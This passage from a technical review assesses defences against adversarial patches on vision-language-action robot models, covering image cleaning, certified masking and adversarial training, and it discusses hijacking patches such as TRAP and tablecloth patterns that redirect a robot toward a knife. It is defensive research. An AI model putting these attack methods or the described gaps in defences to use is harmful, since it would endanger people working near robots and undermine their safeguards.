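| No patch | 68.75% | 67.50% | 50.00% | 30.00% |
| Grey square | 67.92% | 59.17% | 53.33% | 28.33% |
| Scrambled patch | 69.58% | 61.25% | 43.33% | 18.33% |
| Adversarial patch | 0.00% | 52.92% | 0.00% | 38.33% |

Going from no successes to 52.92% is a large recovery, to about three quarters of OpenVLA's success rate on clean images. A sped-up version of PAD reached 40.83% in the same test. Zhu and colleagues ran APEX, a newer find-and-repair method, on only two of the four task sets. It reached 41.67% and 53.33% on those sets, compared with 70.00% and 65.00% for RECLAIM.

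With the same settings, RECLAIM reached 53.75% against the patch from Xu and colleagues and 54.58% against the one from Lu and colleagues. It did worst, at 38.33%, against the other patch from Wang and colleagues, which changes the direction the gripper moves. All four attacks are designed to make the robot fail.

The results were much weaker on a second model, NORA. The main patch lowered NORA's success rate from 61.25% to 37.08%, and RECLAIM raised it to only 40.12%, recovering about an eighth of the loss. Zhu and colleagues still count this as support for the claim that RECLAIM protects different models.

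On clean pictures, the cleaning step lowers success by only 1.25 points overall, and Zhu and colleagues say the damage is concentrated in the long tasks. Success there fell from 50% to 30%, but with 20 trials that is only four more failures and could be partly chance. The tests with harmless patches give better evidence because they used 60 trials per task set. Success on the long tasks fell by 25 points with either patch. With the grey square, success also fell from 80.00% to 58.33% on the tasks that vary the spatial layout, so the damage isn't limited to the long tasks.

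On the long tasks, the defended robot did better with a real attack in view than with a harmless square. A plausible explanation is that RECLAIM edits something the robot needs when no patch dominates the attention map. The areas it edited hardly overlapped the harmless squares. Most robots will rarely have an attacker nearby, so this weakness matters more than its place in the paper suggests.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

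| Version of RECLAIM | Task success under the main attack |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.92% |
| No discount for the robot's arm | 50.42% |
| Inpainting as the only edit | 47.92% |
| Grey blending as the only edit | 37.50% |
| Every suggested box filled with grey, no scoring | 7.08% |
| New search at every step, no memory | 4.17% |

The attention map isn't enough by itself, because painting over everything it flags leaves the robot almost unable to complete its tasks. The defense relies mainly on the scoring to distinguish the patch from useful parts of the scene. Surprisingly, searching at every step fails (last row), probably because the chosen edit keeps changing, so the patch reappears and the robot receives an inconsistent series of images.

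RECLAIM averages 548.9 milliseconds per control step, about twice the undefended time. PAD takes about 2.4 seconds and APEX about 6.3. RECLAIM's average combines ordinary steps of about 263 milliseconds with a full search of nearly 5.9 seconds every 20 steps. A simulation can pause during the search, but a real arm would have to stop or keep moving on an old decision. If somebody put a patch on the table just after a search, it could affect the robot's actions for about five seconds before the next search.

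Zhu and colleagues did not report testing RECLAIM against an adaptive attacker. They prepared the patches in advance, without adjusting them to the defense. Unlike certified masking, RECLAIM also has no proof of robustness, so the success rates measured on these patches could be lower for others.

### From failing robots to hijacked ones

OpenVLA has no reasoning chain, so these results don't show whether RECLAIM can restore the carrot to a hijacked plan. There are a few reasons to doubt that it can.

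RECLAIM depends on the patch attracting attention, but in the TRAP example on MolmoAct, attention went to the attacker's coke can. Huang and colleagues measured attention inside the language model while it wrote the chain, whereas RECLAIM uses the vision encoder, so a TRAP patch might still stand out in RECLAIM's map. If it doesn't, RECLAIM might draw its box around the coke can instead. Greying out the can could help by hiding the attacker's object, but the patch would remain in the image.

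The entropy term is a bigger worry because it rewards certainty. It seems reasonable to assume that a more certain model is less affected by the attack when a patch makes a robot flail, but a hijacked robot may be entirely certain about picking up the knife. RECLAIM compares the model's certainty after each edit with its certainty on the unedited image, so if the hijacked prediction is confident, RECLAIM may penalize an edit that breaks the attack.

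Suppose, using invented numbers, that one edit removes 75% of the attention from the patch but leaves the robot hesitating between the carrot and the knife. With an entropy penalty of 0.1, it scores 0.65. Another edit removes only 60% of the attention and leaves the knife plan intact, but it makes the robot more certain of that plan. With a bonus of 0.2, it scores 0.80 and wins, because the score doesn't depend on whether the robot is doing what the user asked. The entropy term is limited to 0.3, so it can only change which edit wins when the reductions in attention are fairly close. Nobody has measured how confident hijacked models are.

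RECLAIM also faces practical obstacles. It calculates entropy from the probabilities of separate action tokens. MolmoAct provides these probabilities, but GraspVLA and InstructVLA generate movements by flow matching, so a defender would need another measure of certainty for them. A full search on OpenVLA takes about as long as 22 ordinary steps. InstructVLA takes nearly 1.3 seconds per pass, so the same search would take roughly half a minute if the model had to write its reasoning again for every trial edit.

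### Evidence from TRAP's own tests

Huang and colleagues did not test any of these cleaning methods, but they did cover parts of their patches in simulation, which is a crude version of what a repair does. The attack success rates were:

| Part of the patch covered | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at the edge | 44.4% | 62.9% | 8.6% |
| 10%, in the centre | 2.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
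| 25%, at the edge | 0.0% | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| 25%, in the centre | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| 50%, edge or centre | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An image-cleaning defence wouldn't have to find the whole TRAP patch, since covering a tenth of it in the right place nearly stopped the attack on two of the three models. RECLAIM's edits covered 78.76% of the patch on average in the OpenVLA tests. It's uncertain whether RECLAIM would find TRAP patches equally well, but if it did, even rough repairs might be enough.

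The path scores suggest that the arms controlled by two of the models went back to heading roughly where the user wanted, which the low attack success rate alone can't show because the robot could also have done nothing. With the central tenth of the patch covered, MolmoAct scored −0.32 and GraspVLA −0.41, about the same as with a patch of random noise. InstructVLA scored −0.09, compared with −0.33 with random noise, so it was still partly off course. Huang and colleagues did not report how often the robots then completed the user's task.

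Defenders can also preprocess the instruction. Huang and colleagues reworded the request for the task on which the attack worked best, for example from "pick orange" to "grasp the orange". Attack success fell from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, but only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct. Adding harmless words, as in "go ahead and pick orange", lowered it to 44.8% on InstructVLA and 60.0% on MolmoAct.

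Huang and colleagues suspect that InstructVLA is more sensitive because it reasons in text, while MolmoAct reasons through points on the image. They left out GraspVLA because its instructions hardly vary. Rewording every request would take a robot's owner almost no effort and may be worth doing for a model like InstructVLA. But on one task, the attack would still succeed one time in four, even though the attacker hadn't planned for the rewording.

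### When the patch is the tablecloth

In simulation, covering a tenth of the patch at its centre completely stopped the attack on GraspVLA. In the physical tablecloth tests, the attack on the same model still worked in more than a third of trials with objects lying on the pattern, which makes the simulated results on covering look less reassuring.

The smaller printed patch was 20 centimetres square, and the tablecloth measured 57 by 43 centimetres, about six times the area. The attack still worked when Huang and colleagues moved, added or removed objects on the cloth, so an attacker can evidently make a pattern that works on a crowded table. It is not known how much of a tablecloth a defence would need to cover.

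Covering it is also much harder. In most of the tests above, the patch sits in the background, away from anything the robot needs, and Zhu and colleagues put theirs there on purpose. When the carrot is lying on the patch, blacking out the patch may black out the carrot too, or leave it surrounded by black, unlike anything in the robot's training data. RECLAIM edits rectangular boxes, so a box large enough to hold the cloth would include everything on it, and RECLAIM also screens boxes by area. Inpainting a smaller box would fill it with colours from the surrounding cloth, which is part of the attack.

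Natural-looking patches pose a separate problem for methods that search for something out of place. Han and colleagues found that DURA patches were closer to the patch-free scene than three older types were on six measures of image quality. A diffusion model generated those patches, so a detector like DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to identify what looks abnormal, may miss them. None of these studies tested DIFFender against DURA patches.

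An ordinary picture of the kind that DURA starts from, with no adversarial changes, raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. The adversarial version made OpenVLA fail every task when the attacker had full access to the model. A real robot arm putting bread in a basket froze when the printed patch came into view, resumed when Han and colleagues took it away, and froze again when they put it back. DURA dictates movements and doesn't target a reasoning chain, so it shows only that an ordinary-looking patch can control a robot.

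For a tablecloth, outlining the objects and recolouring everything between them is probably more promising, an approach closer to BYOVLA than to RECLAIM. The defence would have to preserve the carrot's edges exactly and use a plain colour that the robot's model can handle. It would also have to treat the cloth as irrelevant, which would be wrong if the user had asked the robot to fold it.

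## Masking with a mathematical guarantee

Image-cleaning methods must find a patch before removing it, and an attacker can try to make it hard to find. A defender can avoid the search by covering every possible position in turn. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) used this idea to protect image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture. It also provided a certificate, a proof that the output stays within stated limits for every attack of a stated kind. Robots needed a different version of the proof because their outputs are movements, not names.

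### Covering every position

PatchCleanser makes many copies of a picture and blanks out a different square in each. If the squares are large enough and overlap enough, at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch p pixels wide and masks spaced s pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

m = p + s − 1

In the 224 by 224 pixel images that Xiang and colleagues used, a square patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide. In a six-by-six grid of masks, each mask must then be 64 pixels wide. Using fewer masks reduces computing time, but each one has to be bigger and hides more of the scene.

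The classifier labels all 36 masked copies. If the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If the image contains a patch, the copy that hides it will usually get the right label while others get the attacker's label, so the labels differ. The attacker can influence every copy that still shows part of the patch, so the wrong label may well be in the majority.

PatchCleanser settles the disagreement with a second round of masking. It takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds each mask in turn on top of the first. If the first mask already hid the patch, the second only hides more of an ordinary picture, and the label should stay the same. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change. PatchCleanser therefore accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the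 majority label.

The proof depends on a test that the defender runs on clean pictures. If the classifier labels a picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change PatchCleanser's answer for that picture, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 62.1% of the test pictures met this condition for a patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. The test requires the correct label, so defenders can use it to estimate how often the defence will hold, but not to certify a new picture whose label they don't know.

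An earlier masking defence, Minority Reports, only detected patches, so an attacker could trigger an alert every time. PatchCleanser always returns an answer, which makes it a better starting point for a robot that has to finish a task.

### From labels to movements

Two masked pictures may both get the label "carrot", but they will rarely produce exactly the same movement numbers. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore ask whether the movements are close enough. (Hui Lu, their lead author, also led the work on patches that transfer between robot models.)

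For each mask i, the robot's model predicts a chunk of movements, A_i, from the picture with that mask applied. It then adds each second mask j and predicts another chunk, A_ij. The distance between the two predictions is

d(A_ij, A_i) = average of (actual difference / largest possible difference)

The average covers every number in the movements the robot will carry out before its next decision. The largest possible difference is the furthest a number can be from its value in A_i while staying within its allowed range, so d runs from 0 to 1.

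Some pairs of masks change the movements a lot even when there is no patch, perhaps because they hide the gripper. Lu and colleagues run the robot in clean scenes, record d for each pair, and take the 95th percentile as that pair's normal variation, Q_ij. Dividing by it gives the normalised disagreement:

z_ij = d(A_ij, A_i) / Q_ij

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

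The method accepts a single-mask prediction A_i only if z_ij is at or below a threshold T for every second mask j. It tries the first masks in order, and the robot carries out the first prediction that passes. If none passes, the robot carries out the prediction with the smallest disagreement found, and the method marks that decision as uncertified. An episode (one whole attempt at a task) is certified only if every decision in it passes.

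To set T, Lu and colleagues use a separate group of clean episodes and give each one a score:

E = max over decisions of [ min over i of ( max over j of z_ij ) ]

From the inner bracket outwards, the formula takes the largest disagreement for each first mask, then the smallest of those values at each decision, then the largest of the results across the episode. E is therefore the lowest threshold at which the whole episode would have passed. T is a value from the ranked list of scores, chosen so that a new clean episode passes with probability at least 1 − α. This method, called conformal calibration, assumes that the new episode comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones.

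The main tests used an α of 0.5, so up to half of all clean episodes could fail the check. Failing doesn't stop the robot, but these failures would be false alarms if someone used the check as an alarm. A smaller α would let more clean episodes pass, but the check would also accept larger disagreements.

### An example with three masks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a movement is a single number, from −1 (full speed towards the carrot) to +1 (full speed towards the knife), and the user asked for the carrot. There are three masks, and only mask 3 covers the patch. Normal variation is 0.05 for every pair, and the threshold is 2, so the method tolerates a distance of up to 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

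| First mask | First mask only | Mask 1 added | Mask 2 added | Mask 3 added | Largest z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.58 | −0.55 | 14.4 | Rejected |
| Mask 2 | +0.56 | +0.58 | +0.56 | −0.50 | 13.6 | Rejected |
| Mask 3 | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.60 | 1.25 | Accepted |

With mask 1 alone, the patch is still visible and the model predicts a movement of +0.60, towards the knife. Adding mask 3 hides the patch, and the prediction changes to −0.55, a difference of 1.15. No movement can differ from +0.60 by more than 1.60, so d is about 0.72 and z is about 14.4. In the last row, the largest difference is 0.10, so z is 1.25. The robot carries out −0.60 and moves towards the carrot.

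The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is. Every row contains a prediction made with mask 3, which the attacker can't influence because mask 3 leaves no patch pixels in the picture. To get the first row accepted, the attacker would have to move the mask 1 prediction to between about −0.72 and −0.41, which would still send the arm towards the carrot.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to any patch that fits inside the assumed square, whatever its pattern. If a decision passes the check, the robot's movement is within the calibrated tolerance of a movement that the same model would have predicted in the same situation from a masked picture with no patch in it. If every decision passes, this holds for the whole episode, even if the patch changes position.

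The patch-free prediction could still be bad, for example if the masks hide the carrot. The attacker can also push every movement to the edge of the tolerance, and these small errors can add up. Lu and colleagues therefore prove task success only by assuming that the robot completes the task whenever its movements stay this close to patch-free predictions throughout an episode. They report that the models keep working under random masks, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it for any particular task.

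Those small errors are some cause for concern, because the tolerance limits their size but lets the attacker choose their direction. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a patch disturb OpenVLA-OFT for five chunks of movement, or two seconds, and then removed it. The robot then succeeded in 36.2% of episodes on long simulated tasks. When they replaced the patch's effect with errors of the same size in random directions, it succeeded in 89.9% of episodes, or 87.0% if the random direction stayed fixed throughout an episode.

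Nothing limited the patch in that experiment, so it probably caused much larger errors than CertVLA would accept. The 36.2% therefore doesn't predict how a certified robot would perform, but it does suggest that a bound on the size of an error is a poor way to predict the damage. Recovery was also much better, at 77.9%, when Wu and colleagues removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the movements. A few uncertified decisions early in a task could therefore leave the robot in a position that later, certified decisions can't correct.

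CertVLA's certificate is also weaker than PatchCleanser's, although both are called "certified". PatchCleanser's test on a clean picture covers every possible patch in advance, whereas CertVLA's check applies only to the episode that took place, so a different patch might leave more episodes without a certificate. Calibration ensures that some first mask passes in most clean decisions, but the first mask that hides the patch may not be one that passes. An attacker who knew the defence could look for patch positions where the model is most sensitive to masking. The theorem still protects any decision that passes, but it doesn't guarantee how many will.

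### How well it worked

Lu and colleagues tested four VLA models on LIBERO, treating each as a direct map from pictures and instruction to movements. None of the attacks targeted a reasoning chain. Some used patches designed to make robots fail, and others used textures that repaint the surface of an object. "Certified" below means that the robot completed the task and every decision passed the check:

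| Model | Patch, task success | Patch, certified | Texture, task success | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

Among the defences covered so far, these are the highest success rates reported for OpenVLA under a patch attack. The extra training probably contributed, since Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of only 76.5% for OpenVLA with no patch. Textures were harder to handle on the long tasks, where OpenVLA succeeded in 37% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 40%.

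The certified rates are higher than expected from the calibration. With α at 0.5, T should be near the median score of the clean episodes, so about half of similar clean episodes should pass, and fewer attacked ones should. Yet OpenVLA-OFT both succeeded and passed every check in 94% of attacked episodes. The calibration episodes may have been harder than the test episodes, or many of them may have had the same score. The theorem holds for any threshold, but these rates may not carry over to another robot.

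The real-robot results were much less impressive. Over ten trials of a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded nine times without a patch and four times with one. With the patch and CertVLA, it succeeded six times, three of them with a certificate. This recovers 40% of the loss, as Lu and colleagues report, but the gain is only two trials and could easily be chance.

In the tests that varied one setting at a time, they kept either the certified patch at 38 pixels wide or the mask at 75. By PatchCleanser's formula, a five-by-five grid of 25 masks that size can cover a 38-pixel patch anywhere in a 224-pixel image. They also used a grid of 64 masks. Success and certification both fell as they enlarged either the certified patch or the masks. A 75-pixel mask cannot cover a patch wider than 75 pixels, however closely the defender spaces the masks.

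### Whether a reasoning patch would fit

The proof doesn't depend on how the model turns a picture into movements, so CertVLA should cover both routes of attack on a reasoning VLA. Nobody has tested this inference on a reasoning attack, however, and two details of how such models work could invalidate it.

The proof assumes that the same picture always leads to the same prediction. For GraspVLA and InstructVLA, a defender would have to use the same starting noise for every masked copy. The model would also have to choose the words or numbers in its reasoning chain without randomness. Otherwise, some of the disagreement between predictions for different copies would be due to chance.

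If InstructVLA wrote "pick up the knife" from the unmasked picture and reused that sentence for every masked copy, its predictions for all the copies might agree on the knife, and the check would pass. InstructVLA therefore has to write a new reasoning chain from each masked copy, so it can't save computation by reusing one.

The patch also has to fit inside the certified square. Huang and colleagues found that a robot running MolmoAct still mostly obeyed the user when the TRAP patch filled about 1.9% of the image, but stalled at 2.6%. In a 224 by 224 image, 2.6% is a square of about 36 by 36 pixels, and CertVLA's 38-pixel square covers about 2.9%. The certificate would therefore cover the patch size that stalled MolmoAct, but few of the larger sizes at which the attacker took control.

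Even the 36-pixel comparison is generous to the defense, because a patch lying flat on a table usually looks wider than it is tall. A patch that covered the same 2.6% of the image but looked twice as wide as tall would measure about 51 by 26 pixels and extend beyond the square. On a robot with a wrist camera, the patch would also grow in the image as the gripper approached it. Wu and colleagues' patch was 50 pixels wide from the start. To cover it with 25 masks, each mask would have to be 84 pixels wide and would hide 14% of the image.

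A tablecloth is far too large for this defence. If the 20-centimetre printed patch appeared 36 pixels wide, the 57 by 43 centimetre tablecloth would measure about 103 by 77 pixels at the same scale, viewed from directly above. A five-by-five grid of mask positions would then need masks 127 pixels wide. One such mask would hide about a third of the picture, and two could hide nearly two thirds.

A mask that hides the whole cloth also hides any carrot lying on it, so the patch-free prediction comes from a picture without the object the user asked for. The theorem would still be true, but the prediction used to judge the robot's movement would be a guess. Even for classifiers, the guarantee weakens quickly as patches get larger. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch 64 pixels wide, but 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide.

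An attacker could also use two patches, which CertVLA's guarantee doesn't cover because it assumes a single connected region. PatchCleanser can cover two by trying every combination of two masks, but its certified accuracy falls. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 63.2% for one patch filling 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each.

Masks might also help against patches too big for the proof to cover. In simulation, covering a small area at the centre of the TRAP patch often stopped the attack, so a mask that hid only part of a large patch might work too. The evidence for that protection would be test results, as it is for any image-cleaning method.

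### The cost in time

Each mask requires another run of the robot's model. Xiang and colleagues' defense took 672.4 milliseconds per picture with its 36 masks and an ordinary classifier. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 78.8 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

The main CertVLA paper gives no running time, but the procedure allows an estimate. With 25 masks, each decision takes at least 26 predictions, because even if the first mask passes, the procedure needs one prediction with that mask alone and 25 with a second mask added. InstructVLA needs nearly 1.3 seconds per prediction, so making all 26 one after another would take about 34 seconds, whereas a robot running OpenVLA-OFT moves for only 0.4 seconds between decisions.

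An attack makes the wait longer. If only the thirteenth mask hid the patch, the method would reject each of the first twelve when it tried the thirteenth as the second mask, then accept the thirteenth after a full set of checks. This would take 194 predictions, or a little over four minutes. If every first mask failed at its last check, the decision would take 650 predictions and about 14 minutes, and the robot would still have no certificate.

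A defender could usually save time by starting with the mask that passed last time, and the proof would still hold. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel. With 25 processors, InstructVLA could check one first mask in about the time of a normal prediction, but few robots carry that much hardware. GraspVLA, at 200 milliseconds per prediction, would need at least 5.2 seconds on a single processor. Xiang and colleagues also suggest checking only some of the frames in a video, but the robot would then make uncertified movements in between.

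*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed the second round of masks for image classifiers. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover the patch, wherever it is. If the labels predicted from the masked images disagree, it looks for a label that appears exactly k times. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, and certified accuracy was up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The method can't be applied directly to robot movements because counting works only when labels match exactly.

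Masking with a guarantee might work on part of a reasoning chain. The object named in InstructVLA's text is a label, so a defender could mask the picture in different ways, let the model write its text for each copy, and count how often each object is named. This would need far fewer predictions than CertVLA, and the model could stop before generating movements. Nobody has tried it, and it would protect only the text, so the patch could still change the movements through InstructVLA's decoder.

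## Training the model to resist attacks

CertVLA runs the robot's model many times for every decision. Training a model to resist attacks does the extra computation before deployment, so the robot runs at its normal speed. At least four teams have tried this on VLA models, and all four report gains.

None of the four teams tested their training against an attack on reasoning, and nobody else seems to have tested a training defence this way. All four used models that go straight from the image and instruction to movements, and three published before TRAP appeared. Any claim that their methods would protect a reasoning chain is therefore an inference.

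### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training gives the model a demonstration and adjusts its weights so that its movements come closer to the demonstrated ones. Adversarial training adds a step before each adjustment. The trainer looks for the change to the input that makes the model's error largest, then trains the model to produce the correct movement despite that change. For a patch, the formula is

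min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(π_θ(O′, I), a) ]

θ is the model's weights, O′ is the camera picture with the patch δ in it, and a is the demonstrated movement. L measures how far the model's movement is from a. Δ is the set of patches the trainer considers, such as every possible pattern in a square 50 pixels wide. The attacker chooses δ to make L as large as possible (the inner "max"), and the defender chooses θ to make the resulting L as small as possible (the outer "min").

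No trainer can try every pattern in Δ, so the search usually starts from one pattern and changes it in small steps that raise the model's error. This finds a harmful patch, but not necessarily the worst one. Each step requires another run of the model, which limits how many steps are practical. Most versions of this training include a separate term for unattacked pictures, because a model trained only on attacked ones may get worse at its normal work.

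### Hardening the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues published a defence alongside the patch that made OpenVLA fail every task, an attack they call EDPA. They retrained only the vision encoder. With E for the encoder in training and E₀ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

½ ‖E(O) − E₀(O)‖² + ½ ‖E(O′) − E₀(O)‖²

The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary pictures where they were. The second pulls the vectors for a patched picture towards those for the same picture without the patch. The language model should then receive roughly the same vectors as before, so it needs no retraining.

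Training alternates between one step that changes the patch to distort the vectors more and one step that changes the encoder to resist the patch. Every 1,000 steps, the patch restarts from random noise, so the encoder can't rely on memorising one pattern.

Task success for OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO task sets, came out as follows. Each figure covers 6,000 episodes, and the last two patches are the ones from Wang and colleagues:

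| What is in the picture | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA patch | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Patch that pushes movements to extremes | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Patch that changes the gripper's direction | 2.6% | 38.6% |

Performance on clean pictures drops only slightly, and a patch of random noise no longer does any real harm. The encoder never trained on either of Wang and colleagues' patches, so the last two rows are a fair test of unseen attacks.

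These results probably don't cover adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches against the retrained encoder, as an attacker with access to its weights would. Patches made for the old encoder are a weak test of the new one, so the 34.2% figure may be optimistic.

Success rates also varied widely around the average. Under the EDPA patch, the retrained model completed 60.6% of the tasks that vary the spatial layout but only 8.8% of the long ones. Training on recorded demonstrations may explain part of the gap. A single mistake can put the robot in a situation that no recording covers, and according to one theoretical account, the resulting errors grow with the square of the task's length.

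RECLAIM did better than the retrained encoder against the EDPA patch and the patch that pushes movements to extremes, with success rates above 50% against both. The two defenses did about equally well against the third patch. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. Unlike RECLAIM, the retrained encoder doesn't slow the robot down.

A patch sometimes covers an object that the task requires. The loss then trains the encoder to output vectors for something it can't see, and Xu and colleagues warn that this could make the encoder worse. With TRAP's tablecloth, the objects lie on top of the pattern instead, and an encoder trained only on squares pasted over the scene may not resist it.

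The patches in these experiments also tended to look like robot arms, whichever attack produced them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is in nearly every training picture. If so, the retrained encoder may have learned mainly to ignore fake arms. That would help little against a patch that resembles a knife, as one of the printed TRAP patches seems to.

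### Training on many kinds of disturbance

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) defended π0 against a much wider range of problems. They list 17 disturbances, including camera noise, dead pixels, stray objects, reworded instructions and faulty motors, but no adversarial patches.

A rotated picture or a reworded request doesn't change what the robot should do, so the loss requires the same movement either way:

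L(O, I) + λ × max over ω of L(ω(O, I))

Here ω is one type of disturbance and λ sets how much the disturbed examples count. Some types are easy to resist and teach the model little, so the trainer picks the type with the highest score at each step:

score(ω) = r(ω) + α √(log n / n_ω)

The first part, r, is how much that disturbance has been raising the model's error. The second part is larger for types the trainer has rarely used. In it, n is the number of steps so far, n_ω is the number spent on ω, and α sets how much weight this part gets.

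Guo and colleagues added two worst-case searches to training. One changes each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The other shifts the demonstrated movement by up to about 1.5% of its range, so that the model also learns from slightly wrong movements.

Average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. The most striking rise was under dead pixels, from 20.8% to 93.8%. The model had trained on most of the kinds of disturbance tested, but not on external pushes to the arm, where success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The tests did not include an adaptive attacker.

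Training on randomly chosen disturbances, without the other parts of the method, gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training, so adding variety to the training pictures was not enough by itself.

The gap was larger on a real arm. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations of one task, the defended model succeeded in 95.0% of disturbed trials, compared with 65.0% for ordinary π0.

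These results provide little evidence about patches, though, because the pixel search allowed changes of about 3% of full brightness, whereas a patch can change every pixel in its region completely.

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue that clean and disturbed examples pull a model in different directions. Clean pictures reward close attention to detail, and disturbed ones reward ignoring some of it. They therefore train in two stages. The model first learns from corrupted instructions and then corrupted pictures, both of increasing severity. Afterwards it trains only on clean examples. Both stages use the ordinary movement loss:

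Stage 1: minimise the average over δ of L(δ(O, I), a)

Stage 2: minimise L(O, I, a)

In this formula δ can be any of the disturbances, and the trainer draws it at random. There is an average where adversarial training has a maximum, so strictly speaking this is training on varied data. The results for OpenVLA were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.25% | 69.25% |
| Corrupted instructions, types used in training | 47.14% | 68.14% |
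| Corrupted instructions, unseen types | 44.85% | 55.80% |
| Corrupted pictures, types used in training | 47.04% | 51.25% |
| Corrupted pictures, unseen types | 68.56% | 68.63% |

The last row is weaker evidence of a complete failure to generalise than it seems. The unseen image disturbances were four kinds of flickering noise that hardly affected OpenVLA in the first place, so there was little lost performance to recover.

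Tests with a patch of random noise are more informative. Xie and colleagues included such a patch among their training disturbances, and the success rate with it in view rose from 50.25% to 57.75%. Training the encoder on EDPA patches raised success by almost 20 percentage points in a similar test. The two teams' noise patches may have differed, but training on patches seems to protect against patches much better than training on a broad mix of disturbances.

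Xie and colleagues also compared their method, STRONG-VLA, with RobustVLA on a shared set of disturbances. Under strong camera noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of trials without a defence, 1.0% with STRONG-VLA and 60.9% with RobustVLA. They attribute the difference to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. Under milder noise of the same kind, the STRONG-VLA model had succeeded in 65.00% of trials. A model trained on a disturbance can therefore have almost no protection against a stronger version of it, which is discouraging for the hope that training on a few patches will protect against others.

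The method was also tested on a real arm, but not against adversarial patches or adaptive attacks. With ten trials per condition, it raised successes on a carrot-to-bowl task from two to six when the camera's colours were distorted.

### Training against attacks on the sensors

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (not the CertVLA team) studied attacks that use lasers, projected images, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound. They simulated six such attacks on the camera at three strengths. To defend against them, they fine-tuned each model on data that was 30% attacked, choosing the type and strength of attack at random rather than searching for the most harmful case.

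The table gives average task success, with the attacked columns covering all six camera attacks at medium strength:

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

The test uses the same six attacks as the training mixture, so the results do not cover unseen or adaptive attacks. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as robustness to out-of-distribution disturbances.

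The gains for OpenVLA were also uneven. Success under the ultrasound attack, which blurs the picture, rose from almost zero to 44.4%. Under projected images it rose only from 42.5% to 45.2%, the smallest gain across the six attacks. Projection is the closest of these attacks to a patch, because it adds false content to the scene. The gains may differ because blur looks much the same every time, so a model can learn to handle it more easily than it can learn which parts of a picture are false.

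The trained models were tested only in simulation, which seems to have understated the attack's effect. In simulation, undefended OpenVLA-OFT completed over 95% of tasks under a medium-strength projected image. On a real arm, projection cut its success on a block-moving task from eight of ten trials to one.

### Whether the chain needs separate training

In principle, these defences could also stop reasoning attacks, even though they train the movements or the image vectors and never the reasoning chain. Suppose GraspVLA moved towards the carrot under every possible patch. A patch might still put the bounding box on the knife, but the robot would pick up the carrot anyway, so the corrupted box would do no harm.

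The same goes for the encoder. If it produced exactly the same vectors with and without the patch, the language model would have no reason to write a different chain. (InstructVLA would need both of its image encoders hardened, because its movement decoder has its own.)

Training covers only the patches that the inner search finds, and perhaps others like them, rather than every possible patch. In the CertVLA paper, Lu and colleagues object more generally that resisting the attacks in a test doesn't prove that a model can resist every attack of the same kind. With reasoning attacks, there are also specific reasons to expect the search to look in the wrong place.

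EDPA searches for the patch that distorts the encoder's vectors most. A TRAP patch only has to change whatever determines where the box goes, which might take a much smaller distortion. The encoder's loss adds up the errors across the whole picture, so it could be low even if a patch changes the few numbers that separate the carrot from the knife. Huang and colleagues found a hint of this in InstructVLA, where the attack that worked left the model's internal vectors closer to normal than the attack that failed.

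Searching for the largest movement error has a different problem. A reasoning VLA usually learns each step with the correct earlier steps supplied. When it learns to move, the training data provide the correct chain, so the error is

L(a | R, O′, I), with the correct R

A search that maximises this error looks for patches that disturb the movement while the chain is still about the carrot. When the robot is in use, the model writes its own chain from the patched picture, and that chain may be about the knife.

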